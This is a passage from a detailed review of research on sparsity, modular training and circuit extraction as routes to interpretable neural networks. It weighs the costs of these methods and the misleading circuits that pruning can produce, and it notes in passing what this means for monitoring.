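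Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested functional modularity more directly. They trained one network to calculate five things from the same pair of binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The network had three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a separate block of outputs for each rule. It trained on all five rules from the start, without switching between goals. The L1 penalty covered all of the weights, not just the readout as in the sparse multi-task theorem.

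After training, Shi and colleagues removed one weight at a time and measured how much each rule's output changed. They summarized the results in a score, M, which is higher when the important weights each affect mainly one rule. Without a penalty, the median M was 0.278, 0.375 and 0.277 in the first, second and third hidden blocks of weights. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, the median in the last block reached 0.883. The first block stayed much less specialized, probably because several rules could use the same early computations. A squared penalty had a weaker effect than L1 in the deeper blocks.

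Shi and colleagues then kept only the weights that mattered most for one rule and set the rest to zero. Under the stronger L1 penalty, these subnetworks performed their own rule nearly as well as the full network and did worse on the others. They could also connect the subnetworks for addition and multiplication to calculate a(a + b) without retraining. This also worked without the penalty, but the subnetworks were much larger. A small transformer also yielded subnetworks that specialized in particular rules. However, the clean division between rules was partly built in, because each rule had its own outputs. It is unclear whether the method would find subnetworks for tasks that nobody has labeled.

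These controls separate the effect of the required outputs from that of the penalties, because in each experiment networks with and without a penalty had to learn the same outputs. The task always divided into clear subproblems. Yet without a penalty, no left-right split appeared in any of Clune and colleagues' runs, no separate channels formed in Qian and colleagues' networks, and specialization rose only modestly during training in the five-rule network. The required outputs influenced which modules could form, but a penalty on weights, activations or wiring was the main cause of modularity.

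### What modules cost

Such penalties can hurt performance. Soligo and colleagues applied a version of brain-inspired modular training to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Their agents moved around small grids. When modules first emerged, success rates had fallen by 11.4 percent in a two-dimensional grid with moving obstacles and by 12.5 percent in a three-dimensional version. In a third environment, where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, they fell by 0.8 percent. Training took 17 percent longer on average, though the final networks had about 90 percent fewer parameters.

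Performance fell less in many of Liu and colleagues' tests. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, and accuracy on three simpler tasks stayed at 100 percent. The error on the distance formula rose about tenfold, but from a very low starting point. Qian and colleagues found that stronger noise made small networks more modular and less accurate. But in Clune and colleagues' evolved networks, connection costs improved performance, possibly because smaller networks have fewer parameters to optimize.

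A loss of 10 percent would be too much for most developers of commercial models, who compete on small differences in ability. It might be acceptable for a small system with an important job, where people need to check how it makes decisions. None of these experiments shows how this loss changes with scale, since even the largest networks were tiny compared with current language models.

### Do separate parts have separate jobs?

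Soligo and colleagues tested whether their modules had distinct functions by setting all the parameters in one module to −50, which effectively disabled it. Disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83 percent in the three-dimensional grid, and disabling one in the key task reduced up and down moves by 95 percent. In the obstacle environments, the agent succeeded less often, but the share of its actions that ended in failure did not increase, so the remaining modules could still make reasonable decisions. The separation was weaker in a network with a lighter penalty, where disabling the second of two modules reduced left and right moves by only 42 percent.

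The same penalty helped expose a flaw in an agent that played the video game Pong. The network didn't split into several modules, but it became sparse enough to show strong connections from the opponent's position. The opponent always followed the ball, so the agent could use the opponent's position as a guide, a strategy that would fail against a different player. Earlier work had already found this flaw. When Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained the agent, its performance fell only slightly. People want readable internals for discoveries like this, but this one came from seeing which inputs the network used, not from finding modules.

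Modules that are visible in a network's wiring don't always handle different parts of a problem. Liu and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after 58 the way hours do on a clock. The network's connections formed three clear parallel modules, but all three contributed to the same answer, which Liu and colleagues compare to voting. Removing any one module reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent.

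Units can also share a function without being close together or forming a separate part of the wiring. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, on 20 simple tasks based on animal experiments. They grouped neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. Brain-inspired modular training placed neurons from the same group near each other, while a plain L1 penalty or no penalty left the groups scattered as if at random. The scattering doesn't matter much for a program that can find the groups from their activity. A more serious problem for monitoring, also raised in the paper, is that such groups may only reflect correlations in the inputs and can disappear when the inputs change. A monitor that relies on them would need testing on new kinds of input.

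Béna and Goodman tested whether separate wiring is enough to produce separate functions by building modules into a network from the start and measuring how much they specialized. In general, the modules specialized reliably only when the separation was extreme. A related preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, suggests that useful specialization may require extremely narrow bottlenecks between modules. This is plausible because even a few connections can carry a lot of information. If two modules can exchange information about the left and right sides of an image, neither has to specialize in one side. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules by Jarvis et al., also found that specialization is difficult and depends on the structure of the data.

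This makes Q a poor substitute for a functional test. In Clune and colleagues' experiment, the median Q was 0.42, more than twice the control value and close to the maximum for two modules, yet only 39 percent of runs had separate units that solved the left and right subproblems perfectly. A network could keep its connection penalty low by forming dense clusters that still mix several functions. A person could then name the clusters but would learn little about what each one does.

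Even parts with distinct functions may give an incomplete picture, because a network can perform the same function in several places. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2021), Csordás and colleagues froze trained networks and learned which weights each function needed by switching the others off. The networks often used different weights for different functions, but they generally failed to reuse the same weights when the same function was needed elsewhere. Similarly, the fractured skull network computed the two halves of a symmetric face separately. A monitor that watches only one part of a network where addition happens could therefore miss addition that happens elsewhere.

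## Do sparse activations and sparse attention show what a model is using?

Penalties on connections limit which units can affect each other, but they don't directly limit how many units are active at once. Developers can limit this number by letting each inner component pass on only a few non-zero values. In a transformer, they can apply the limit to the neurons in the MLP layers or to the attention links between positions in the text. The result might be a layer with only eight active neurons, or a position that attends to only two others. Treating these as a complete list of what the model is using has worked fairly well for neurons in a small model, but it can be badly misleading for attention.

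### Keeping only the strongest neurons

A TopK layer computes its activations, then keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the activations (0.2, 1.5, 0, 0.9, 0.1) become (0, 1.5, 0, 0.9, 0). This rule is sensitive to rotation, unlike a loss on the outputs. In the two-neuron network, a plain French sentence gives (1, 0) when each fact has its own neuron and (0.71, 0.71) after the 45-degree rotation. With K = 1, TopK leaves the first pair unchanged but zeroes one of the two activations that the rotated network's readout uses.

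Korznikov and colleagues used this rule, with K = 8, in the five-layer Sparse Transformer, which they trained on TinyStories. The table gives the model's legibility score. GPT-4o mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, then used its description to predict which passages activate that neuron. The score is the average accuracy of these predictions across the neurons.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active neurons allowed | Score |
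|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 0.500 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | All | 0.565 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | All | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | All | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The comparison at equal width shows that most of the gain comes from sparsity, not from having more neurons, and the gap is well outside the margin of error. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to predict text equally well. Tightening the limit further, from 64 active neurons to 8, requires only about 2.3 times the width, according to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models.

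The sparse model's circuits were also small. Korznikov and colleagues looked for circuits behind 16 predictions, including the one about the hungry boy. In 15 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95 percent of the predicted word's probability, and the median was 12. However, other circuits may be able to produce the same word. In a story about a girl who brushed her hair and looked in the mirror, three neurons kept 96 percent of the probability of "mirror". Removing those three neurons still left 90 percent, so the model had other ways to predict the word, which someone watching only those neurons would miss.

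Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of the sparse layers. It matched them fairly closely, but a typical neuron in the new layer combined about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. One new neuron mixed four unrelated sparse neurons, which responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". Training only on the outputs of a layer with legible neurons did not make the new layer's neurons legible. However, the new layer had one-eighth as many neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the two layers were the same size.

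Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find sparse features in a model after training, did not fully recover the original neurons either. Korznikov and colleagues gave one the correct number of directions and the correct number of active ones, but the directions it found had an average similarity of only 0.465 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which also uses sparse features but is trained to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.709. Building sparsity into a model therefore has an advantage over looking for it later, since researchers know exactly which units the layer uses.

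### Why a rarely active neuron can still mix concepts

Earlier experiments at Anthropic were much less encouraging. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports training models with increasingly sparse activations, down to one active neuron at a time. Having only one active neuron rules out superposition, because features then can't be overlapping combinations of neurons. But individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

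Their explanation is that cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, can reward this mixing. For each prediction, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token.

If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present. Otherwise it must give B, C and D a probability of one-third each, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10. The average loss is ¾ × 1.10 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model can always narrow the answer to two tokens, so its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives a lower loss, even though the monosemantic one is easier to describe.

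With squared error instead of cross-entropy, the two arrangements have the same average loss. When the model gives three tokens one-third each, the squared errors add up to (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3, and this happens three-quarters of the time, for an average of 0.5. When it gives two tokens one-half each, the squared errors add up to (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5 every time. The choice of output loss can therefore affect whether inner neurons are monosemantic, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, favors polysemantic ones.

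Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models. The Sparse Transformer's score of 0.866 suggests that sparsity can get much closer to monosemanticity than their experiments implied, but it is well short of perfect, so it doesn't refute their conclusion. The number of neurons may explain the difference. In the example, three neurons would remove the conflict, because A, B and C could each have one and the model could recognize D when all three were off.

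The conflict returns when there are many more features than neurons. Suppose there are 100 equally common features and ten neurons, at most one of which can be on. If ten features get their own neurons and the other 90 share the "off" state, the average loss is 0.9 × ln 90 ≈ 4.05. If all 100 features are spread evenly over the eleven possible states, the average loss falls to about 2.21. The Sparse Transformer had 8,192 neurons per layer and modeled only simple children's stories. A model trained on ordinary web text has far more to represent, and nobody has shown how wide its layers would need to be.

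### Softmax linear units

Before those experiments, Anthropic researchers tried a gentler approach. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax makes large inputs suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0). An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature therefore produces a larger output if it has its own neuron than if it is spread across several.

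On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary models that were 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a LayerNorm step, which rescales all of a layer's activations to a standard spread. The models then performed as well as ordinary models at every size they tested, up to about 50 billion parameters.

To test legibility, members of the team looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 percent to 60 percent. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, it rose only from 33 to 42 percent. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why, but suggested that larger models might have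 more sophisticated neurons, which take longer than two minutes to understand.

The LayerNorm step may also have reintroduced superposition. LayerNorm cancels any change of scale, so it gives the same result for (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) as for (3, 1, 2, 2). If SoLU shrinks a feature spread across many neurons, LayerNorm can enlarge the feature again before it reaches the next layer. A researcher who inspects the activations before LayerNorm sees a few clean neurons with large activations and many tiny values that look unimportant. Elhage and colleagues found evidence that some features were hidden in this way, which would make them harder to find than in an ordinary model.

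A monitor built on the clean neurons would work for the concepts they represent, but it could miss other information that the model uses and that the monitor's designers had dismissed as noise.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their test of legibility. A neuron's strongest activations may all fit one rule while its weaker ones fit several others, especially if training encourages large activations to be clean. The Sparse Transformer's score partly shares this weakness, because the descriptions come from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and the test chooses active passages in proportion to their activation strength. One neuron in the fourth layer responds most strongly to the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow". At about a tenth of its maximum strength, it responds to ordinary words such as "that", "it"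 and "in". TopK removes many weak activations but keeps any that are among the eight largest.

### Sparsity only during training

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, 2025) limited the number of active units only during training. Its small models, trained on TinyStories, used learned gates to select the k most relevant neurons and attention units for each input. Each model made one prediction with all units active and another with only the selected units, and training reduced the sum of the two losses. Removing the gates afterward left a transformer with an ordinary architecture.

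Ferrao and colleagues trained eight versions of a model and measured the circuit that each used to work out who receives something in a sentence. The ordinary model's circuit had 79 connections, and the others had between 30 and 70. A sparse autoencoder also needed fewer features to represent the gated models' activations, with an average of 4.0 for the best gated model and 7.2 for the ordinary one. For one version, they tested how accurately written descriptions of neurons predicted the neurons' activations. The average correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.46, a much smaller improvement than the reduction in circuit size.

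All eight versions predicted text less well, with perplexity rising from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97. The comparison included no ordinary model with equally poor predictions, so some of the simplification could come from the models having learned less. A smaller k also didn't reliably give a smaller circuit. When active units were selected separately in each layer, the circuits had 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections for k = 8, 4, 2 and 1.

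Ferrao and colleagues describe their models as more interpretable but less sparse, because the L1 norm rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a norm of the weights or of the activations. In either case, it is weak evidence that the models became less sparse, because L1 depends on scale as well as on the number of zeros. The more useful finding is that temporarily limiting how many units a model uses can leave it with smaller circuits. They measured those circuits with the gates removed, so the limit no longer applied.

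### Does extreme sparsity destroy legibility?

In March 2026, Roy, Misra and Singh reported a "catastrophic interpretability collapse" when activations became very sparse (*Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*). They studied image models, not language models. Each model compressed and reconstructed simple computer-generated pictures and had a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 neurons attached. They trained each model and its autoencoder together while reducing the number of active neurons from 500 to 50.

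Many neurons died, meaning that they were active on fewer than 0.1 percent of inputs. On dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes, 34 percent were dead by the end. On the more varied 3D Shapes images, the figure was 63 percent. With an L1 penalty, even more died: 42 percent on dSprites and 91 percent on 3D Shapes. Reconstruction error stayed stable throughout, so a developer who checked only the outputs would not have noticed the dead neurons.

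But the dead neurons may be unnecessary rather than hard to interpret. The 3D Shapes images vary in only six ways, so the model may not need thousands of neurons. Roy and colleagues also counted specialized neurons, which carry a lot of information about at least one of those six factors. They found 905 with 500 active neurons, 328 with 50, and 86 with the L1 penalty. Although the number fell, the share of living neurons that were specialized stayed nearly the same, at about 12 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the other two.

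After another 100 epochs of training, the number of specialized neurons on 3D Shapes rose by 82 percent, to about 18 percent of living neurons. On dSprites it fell by 54 percent while the share of dead neurons hardly changed, so legibility does seem to have declined there. It is unclear how much legibility had already been lost on dSprites before this extra training, because one of the paper's tables lists 1,188 specialized neurons after the reduction to 50 active neurons and another lists 328.

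Korznikov and colleagues found far fewer dead neurons despite a stricter limit. Only 3.5 percent died in their main model, but 23 percent died when they doubled the width. They regularly reset neurons that had stopped responding, but Roy and colleagues also tried to revive dead neurons. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups define death differently. In the Sparse Transformer, 8 of 8,192 neurons are active at each position, so the average neuron is active about 0.098 percent of the time, which Roy and colleagues would count as dead. One of the Sparse Transformer's most legible neurons, which responds when a story's characters learn a lesson, is active only 0.03 percent of the time.

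The word "limits" in the paper's title is therefore too strong. The results show that very sparse training can waste most of a network's neurons without affecting its outputs, but not that the remaining neurons must become hard to understand.

### Does sparse attention point to the right words?

Attention seems to show what a model is using even more directly than neurons do. An attention component computes a weighted average of the model's inner states across positions in the text. If it uses sparsemax instead of softmax, many of the weights are exactly zero, which might suggest that the model ignored the words at those positions.

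In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this on two tasks that involved classifying reviews as positive or negative and one that involved classifying newsgroup posts by topic. For each task, they trained transformers and recurrent networks with both softmax and sparsemax attention. They estimated a word's importance by measuring how much the output responded to a small change in the word's input vector or, in some tests, to the word's removal.

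They first checked whether the inner state at each position mainly reflected the word there. Their measure is 0 if a single word determines the state and 1 if every word in the text has equal influence. Depending on the model and task, the averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparsemax. A typical inner state therefore drew on many words with either kind of attention.

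A weight of zero removes the inner state at one position from the average, but the word at that position can still affect the output through other inner states. Suppose a review contains only the words "not good", and the inner state at each position depends equally on both words. If attention gives each position a weight of 0.5, the weights correctly reflect the output's equal dependence on both words. If sparse attention gives the first position a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, the output still depends equally on both words, but someone reading the weights could wrongly conclude that the model used "not" and ignored "good".

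Meister and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in practice. Attention weights matched the importance of inner states much better than the importance of words. As they increased sparsity in the movie-review models, attention matched word importance less closely. They caution that their measures of importance aren't a perfect record of what the model used, so a poor match doesn't prove that attention is wrong.

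The paper appears to contradict itself on one result. It states that as attention gets sparser, influence on the output spreads over more words. But its reported correlations are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which would mean that influence concentrates on fewer words. If the numbers are right, they count in favor of sparse attention. The argument that inner states mix many words doesn't depend on these correlations.

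Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had reached a more favorable conclusion with a different test. They treated an explanation as a message from a classifier to a reader. The message was the four to ten words with the highest attention weights, and the reader, a simple program that ignores word order, had to choose the correct label. When the task was to decide how two sentences are related, the message came from the first sentence, and the reader also saw all of the second. The table gives the reader's accuracy in percent.

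| Attention | Short reviews | IMDb reviews | News topics | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.4 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Entmax | 83.3 | 89.6 | 95.7 | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| Sparsemax | 81.9 | 89.6 | 94.5 | 71.0 | 74.8 |

Sparse attention clearly helped on sentence pairs but made little difference elsewhere. Sparsemax was worse than softmax on short reviews and news topics. Treviso and Martins also measured how often the reader chose the same label as the classifier, which is closer to a test of explanation. However, they warn against comparing these scores between classifiers, and each kind of attention was in a different classifier.

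The advantage also disappeared when people replaced the program and saw the same number of words. On IMDb reviews, they chose the correct label 88 percent of the time with words from softmax attention, 86 percent with entmax and 88 percent with sparsemax. On sentence pairs, the figures were 83, 81 and 80 percent. People did better on sentence pairs when the message included every word with a non-zero weight, reaching 87 percent with entmax and 85 percent with sparsemax, but those messages averaged 13 and 8 words instead of 4.

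The two papers measure different things, so their results don't really conflict. Treviso and Martins show that the words at heavily weighted positions are often useful clues to the right label, which can be true even if the model also relied on many other words. Meister and colleagues tested whether attention identifies the words that affected the model's answer, which matters more to someone monitoring the model. For example, a hiring model that gives zero weight to the position of an applicant's name may still use the name, because the internal states at other positions can contain information about it.

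### Removing most of a model's attention links

Sparse attention may be more useful for tracing how information moves through a model than for identifying important words. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started with language models that had already been trained and continued training them to use as few attention links as possible. They added an on-off gate to every possible link between two positions and solved this problem:

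minimize the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ a chosen target

A developer who uses an ordinary sparsity penalty has to guess how strong to make it. This training procedure adjusts the balance automatically, giving more weight to sparsity while the loss is below the target and more weight to accuracy when the loss rises above it.

The method worked on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on OLMo, with 7 billion. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention links and OLMo kept 0.44 percent. Draye and colleagues set the target losses slightly above the original ones, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo, and both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. OLMo's higher loss corresponds to a small increase in perplexity, about 4 percent, but the model largely kept its scores on a set of standard benchmarks.

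So many links can be removed partly because ordinary attention weights must add up to one, which forces every position to attend to something. The gates let a component attend to nothing. In GPT-2, most positions in a typical attention head (one of several attention units that run in parallel in each layer) attended to nothing.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the circuits behind several simple tasks. They added the most important components until these explained 90 percent of the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one. The circuit for copying a sequence of letters had 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

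The circuits have fewer links partly because they can't include links that training removed. The reduction in heads is better evidence of simplification, because the training objective didn't include the number of heads. As with sparse readouts, however, these circuits explain the new model, and the original GPT-2 may reach the same answers in a different way.

In another example, sparse attention made a prediction easier to trace but did not itself identify the features involved. Draye and colleagues gave both versions of GPT-2 the text "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model should complete with "small". They used transcoders to identify features in the MLP layers, then traced how the features for "large" affected the prediction. In the original model, more than 40 attention heads carried 80 percent of this effect. In the sparse model, only five did, and all five read from the position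 of "large" and wrote to the last position.

Those links show the five heads reading from "large" when the model produces "small". Draye and colleagues traced what made the heads read from that position and found features for both "large" and "opposite". Earlier layers had already brought information about "opposite" into the inner state at "large". A monitor that recorded only the five final links would correctly show where the heads were reading from, but it would miss the word that indicates the meaning should be reversed.

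## Do sparse weights produce circuits that people can read and trust?

Limiting how many neurons are active still leaves each neuron connected to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues removed nearly all of those connections. According to OpenAI, each neuron in their models connects to only a few dozen others. Some of the circuits are small enough to draw on a whiteboard. But later tests showed that the method for extracting circuits can produce a clear diagram of something the full model doesn't do.

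### Training with few connections

Most of the models have eight layers and a design close to GPT-2's, and they learn to predict the next token of Python code. After each update, only the weights with the largest absolute values are kept, and the rest are set to zero. For example, if a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 could keep two, it would become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to replace one of the kept weights.

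Training starts with a dense model and steadily lowers the number of allowed weights, usually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The limit also applies to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. It deliberately excludes a dense table that adjusts the prediction using only the current token. This table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

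At most one in four of the models' activations can be non-zero, a much looser limit than the Sparse Transformer's. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between prediction and circuit size, but too much made it worse. The results therefore come from limiting both weights and activations, although Gao and colleagues varied the weight limit separately and found that sparser weights gave smaller circuits.

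### Finding the circuit for a task

Even with few weights, someone has to work out which ones produce a given behavior. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one task, it chooses whether to end a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string to choose between `.add` and `+=`.

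For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do it. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that carries information between layers. An edge is a non-zero weight that connects two nodes. The search, which they call pruning, gives every node an on-off switch and leaves the model's weights alone. A node that is off stays fixed at its average activation over the training text. An optimizer then adjusts the switches to minimize

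task loss + penalty × (number of nodes left on)

and the search selects the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent, because e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86.

Averaged across the tasks, a sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. When Gao and colleagues also tried switching off only the circuit and keeping the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

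This comparison is direct evidence about output pressure. The sparse models had ordinary outputs and were trained with the ordinary next-token loss, with added constraints on their weights and activations. Tokens that were hard for the sparse models to predict also tended to be hard for the dense models, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models with different random starting weights. The outputs were similar by these measures, but the circuits differed in size by a factor of 16, so a training signal based only on outputs would have done little to favor the model with the smaller circuits.

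### Closing a quote

The circuit for ending a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Given code such as `print("hello`, it works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the signal from the quote detector to find the opening quote, however many tokens ago it appeared. The head then copies the signal about the type of quote to the current position.
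3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching closing quote.

Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way on the task's examples. Elsewhere in the training data, only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in the full model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. A complete account of these four parts would also have to explain the other 32.

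### Counting brackets

In another task, the model must close either one bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside a list or a nested list. The circuit detects each opening bracket, and an attention head averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Another head checks whether the average is above a threshold and, if so, predicts two closing brackets.

The circuit averages opening brackets over the tokens instead of counting them, so it should make predictable mistakes. Suppose it closes two brackets only when the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the same two brackets average only 0.05, so the model should close just one. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list raises the average, so the model should close two brackets when only one is needed.

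Gao and colleagues found both mistakes. The full sparse model failed on long nested lists, and its failures correlated with the strength of the averaged signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These correct predictions are much better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because they were about inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

The bracket circuit is also more complicated than the simple description suggests. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues could only partly explain the circuit for a third task, tracking a variable's type. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code creates the variable, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The researchers chose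 all three circuits because they looked simple, so the other 17 may be harder to explain.

### Larger models and higher costs

Making a model sparser at a fixed size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both. A wider model has more possible places to put its connections, and each neuron needs fewer of them. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

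Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised the related problem of larger circuits in a comment on Gao and colleagues' announcement, noting that the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

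The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units that multiply blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help, but not to make sparse models as efficient as dense ones. They think it's unlikely that anyone will train the most capable models this way. Their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

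### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model might still help researchers understand a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. The training objective rewarded accurate translation, as well as predictions that matched the dense model's when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

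They then changed one node in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In a string that began with a double quote, they changed the sparse model's signal for the quote type from double to single. The dense model's probability of ending the string with a single quote rose steeply. They also edited a node that tracks whether a line begins with a word such as `while` and so should end in a colon. This raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less strongly.

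These results show that a direction found through the sparse model can influence the dense one in the expected way, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Two models could represent the type of quote similarly and still compute it differently. The evidence comes from only two hand-picked nodes and one four-layer dense model.

### Circuits the model doesn't use

A replication in February 2026 trained similar models on simple English stories and tested them on three tasks. They had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence, and decide whether a sentence should end with a period or a question mark. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on both pronoun tasks, but only two of them did on the punctuation task, and the difference was smaller.

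Counting edges favors a sparse model, because it has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. The replication measured circuits by their nodes instead, and the basic result mostly held.

But the replication also found that pruning could succeed on a nonsense task. After a sentence with a male name, the correct answer was "is", and after one with a female name, it was "when". The model had no reason to learn this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer a probability of about 95 percent. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is a smaller difference than we might hope. Pruning has thousands of nodes it can switch off, so it can often find a combination that produces a behavior the full model doesn't have.

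Other circuits performed a real task differently from the full model. In the full model, an attention head in one pronoun circuit focused on the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct the head's attention, so it gave every word equal weight, but the circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded strongly only to names. In another circuit, a node detected questions after pruning but not before, so a researcher who looked only at the pruned circuit would have described a question detector that the full model didn't contain.

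The most worrying result concerned generalization. The sentence "When Peter was sad, Maria hugged" should continue with "him". When the two people have different genders, a model can choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The search used only sentences with people of different genders. The full model was right about 89 percent of the time on these sentences and about 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have relied mostly on the first person.

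Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, as we would expect if they followed the other rule. The circuits were small and accurate on the data used to find them, but they would have led a researcher to the wrong explanation.

The replication's author says these results show that the pruning method is flawed, but are little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. The real computations in a sparse model could still be much simpler than in a dense one, even if pruning sometimes fails to find them. Most of the replication's tests also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but using averages may give more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the simple task of matching "he" or "she" to a name.

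### The normalization loophole

Part of the problem comes from normalization steps such as LayerNorm, which can enlarge weak signals. In simplified form, normalization divides a vector of activations by its length. Suppose the full model's final activations measure 3 in the direction that favors the right token and 4 in an unrelated, perpendicular direction. The vector's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so normalization changes the 3 to 3/5 = 0.6.

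A pruned circuit might keep only a third of that evidence (1) and a smaller share of the unrelated activity (0.5). The length is then about 1.12, and dividing by it gives 0.89 as the evidence for the right token. The circuit therefore favors the right token more strongly than the full model does, even though it has lost two thirds of the evidence. If the circuit had to divide by 5, as the full model does, the result would be 0.2.

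When the replication used the full model's scale, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. This helped the larger model's circuits generalize to sentences about two people of the same gender, but it made the smaller model's circuits generalize worse. Normalization is therefore only part of the explanation.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested circuit size with a similar safeguard, which stops normalization from dividing by a smaller number than it would in the full model. Zhang took densely trained vision transformers, removed 70 or 90 percent of their weights, and retrained the rest. Zhang then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes and compared the sizes of circuits that matched their own models' decisions equally well.

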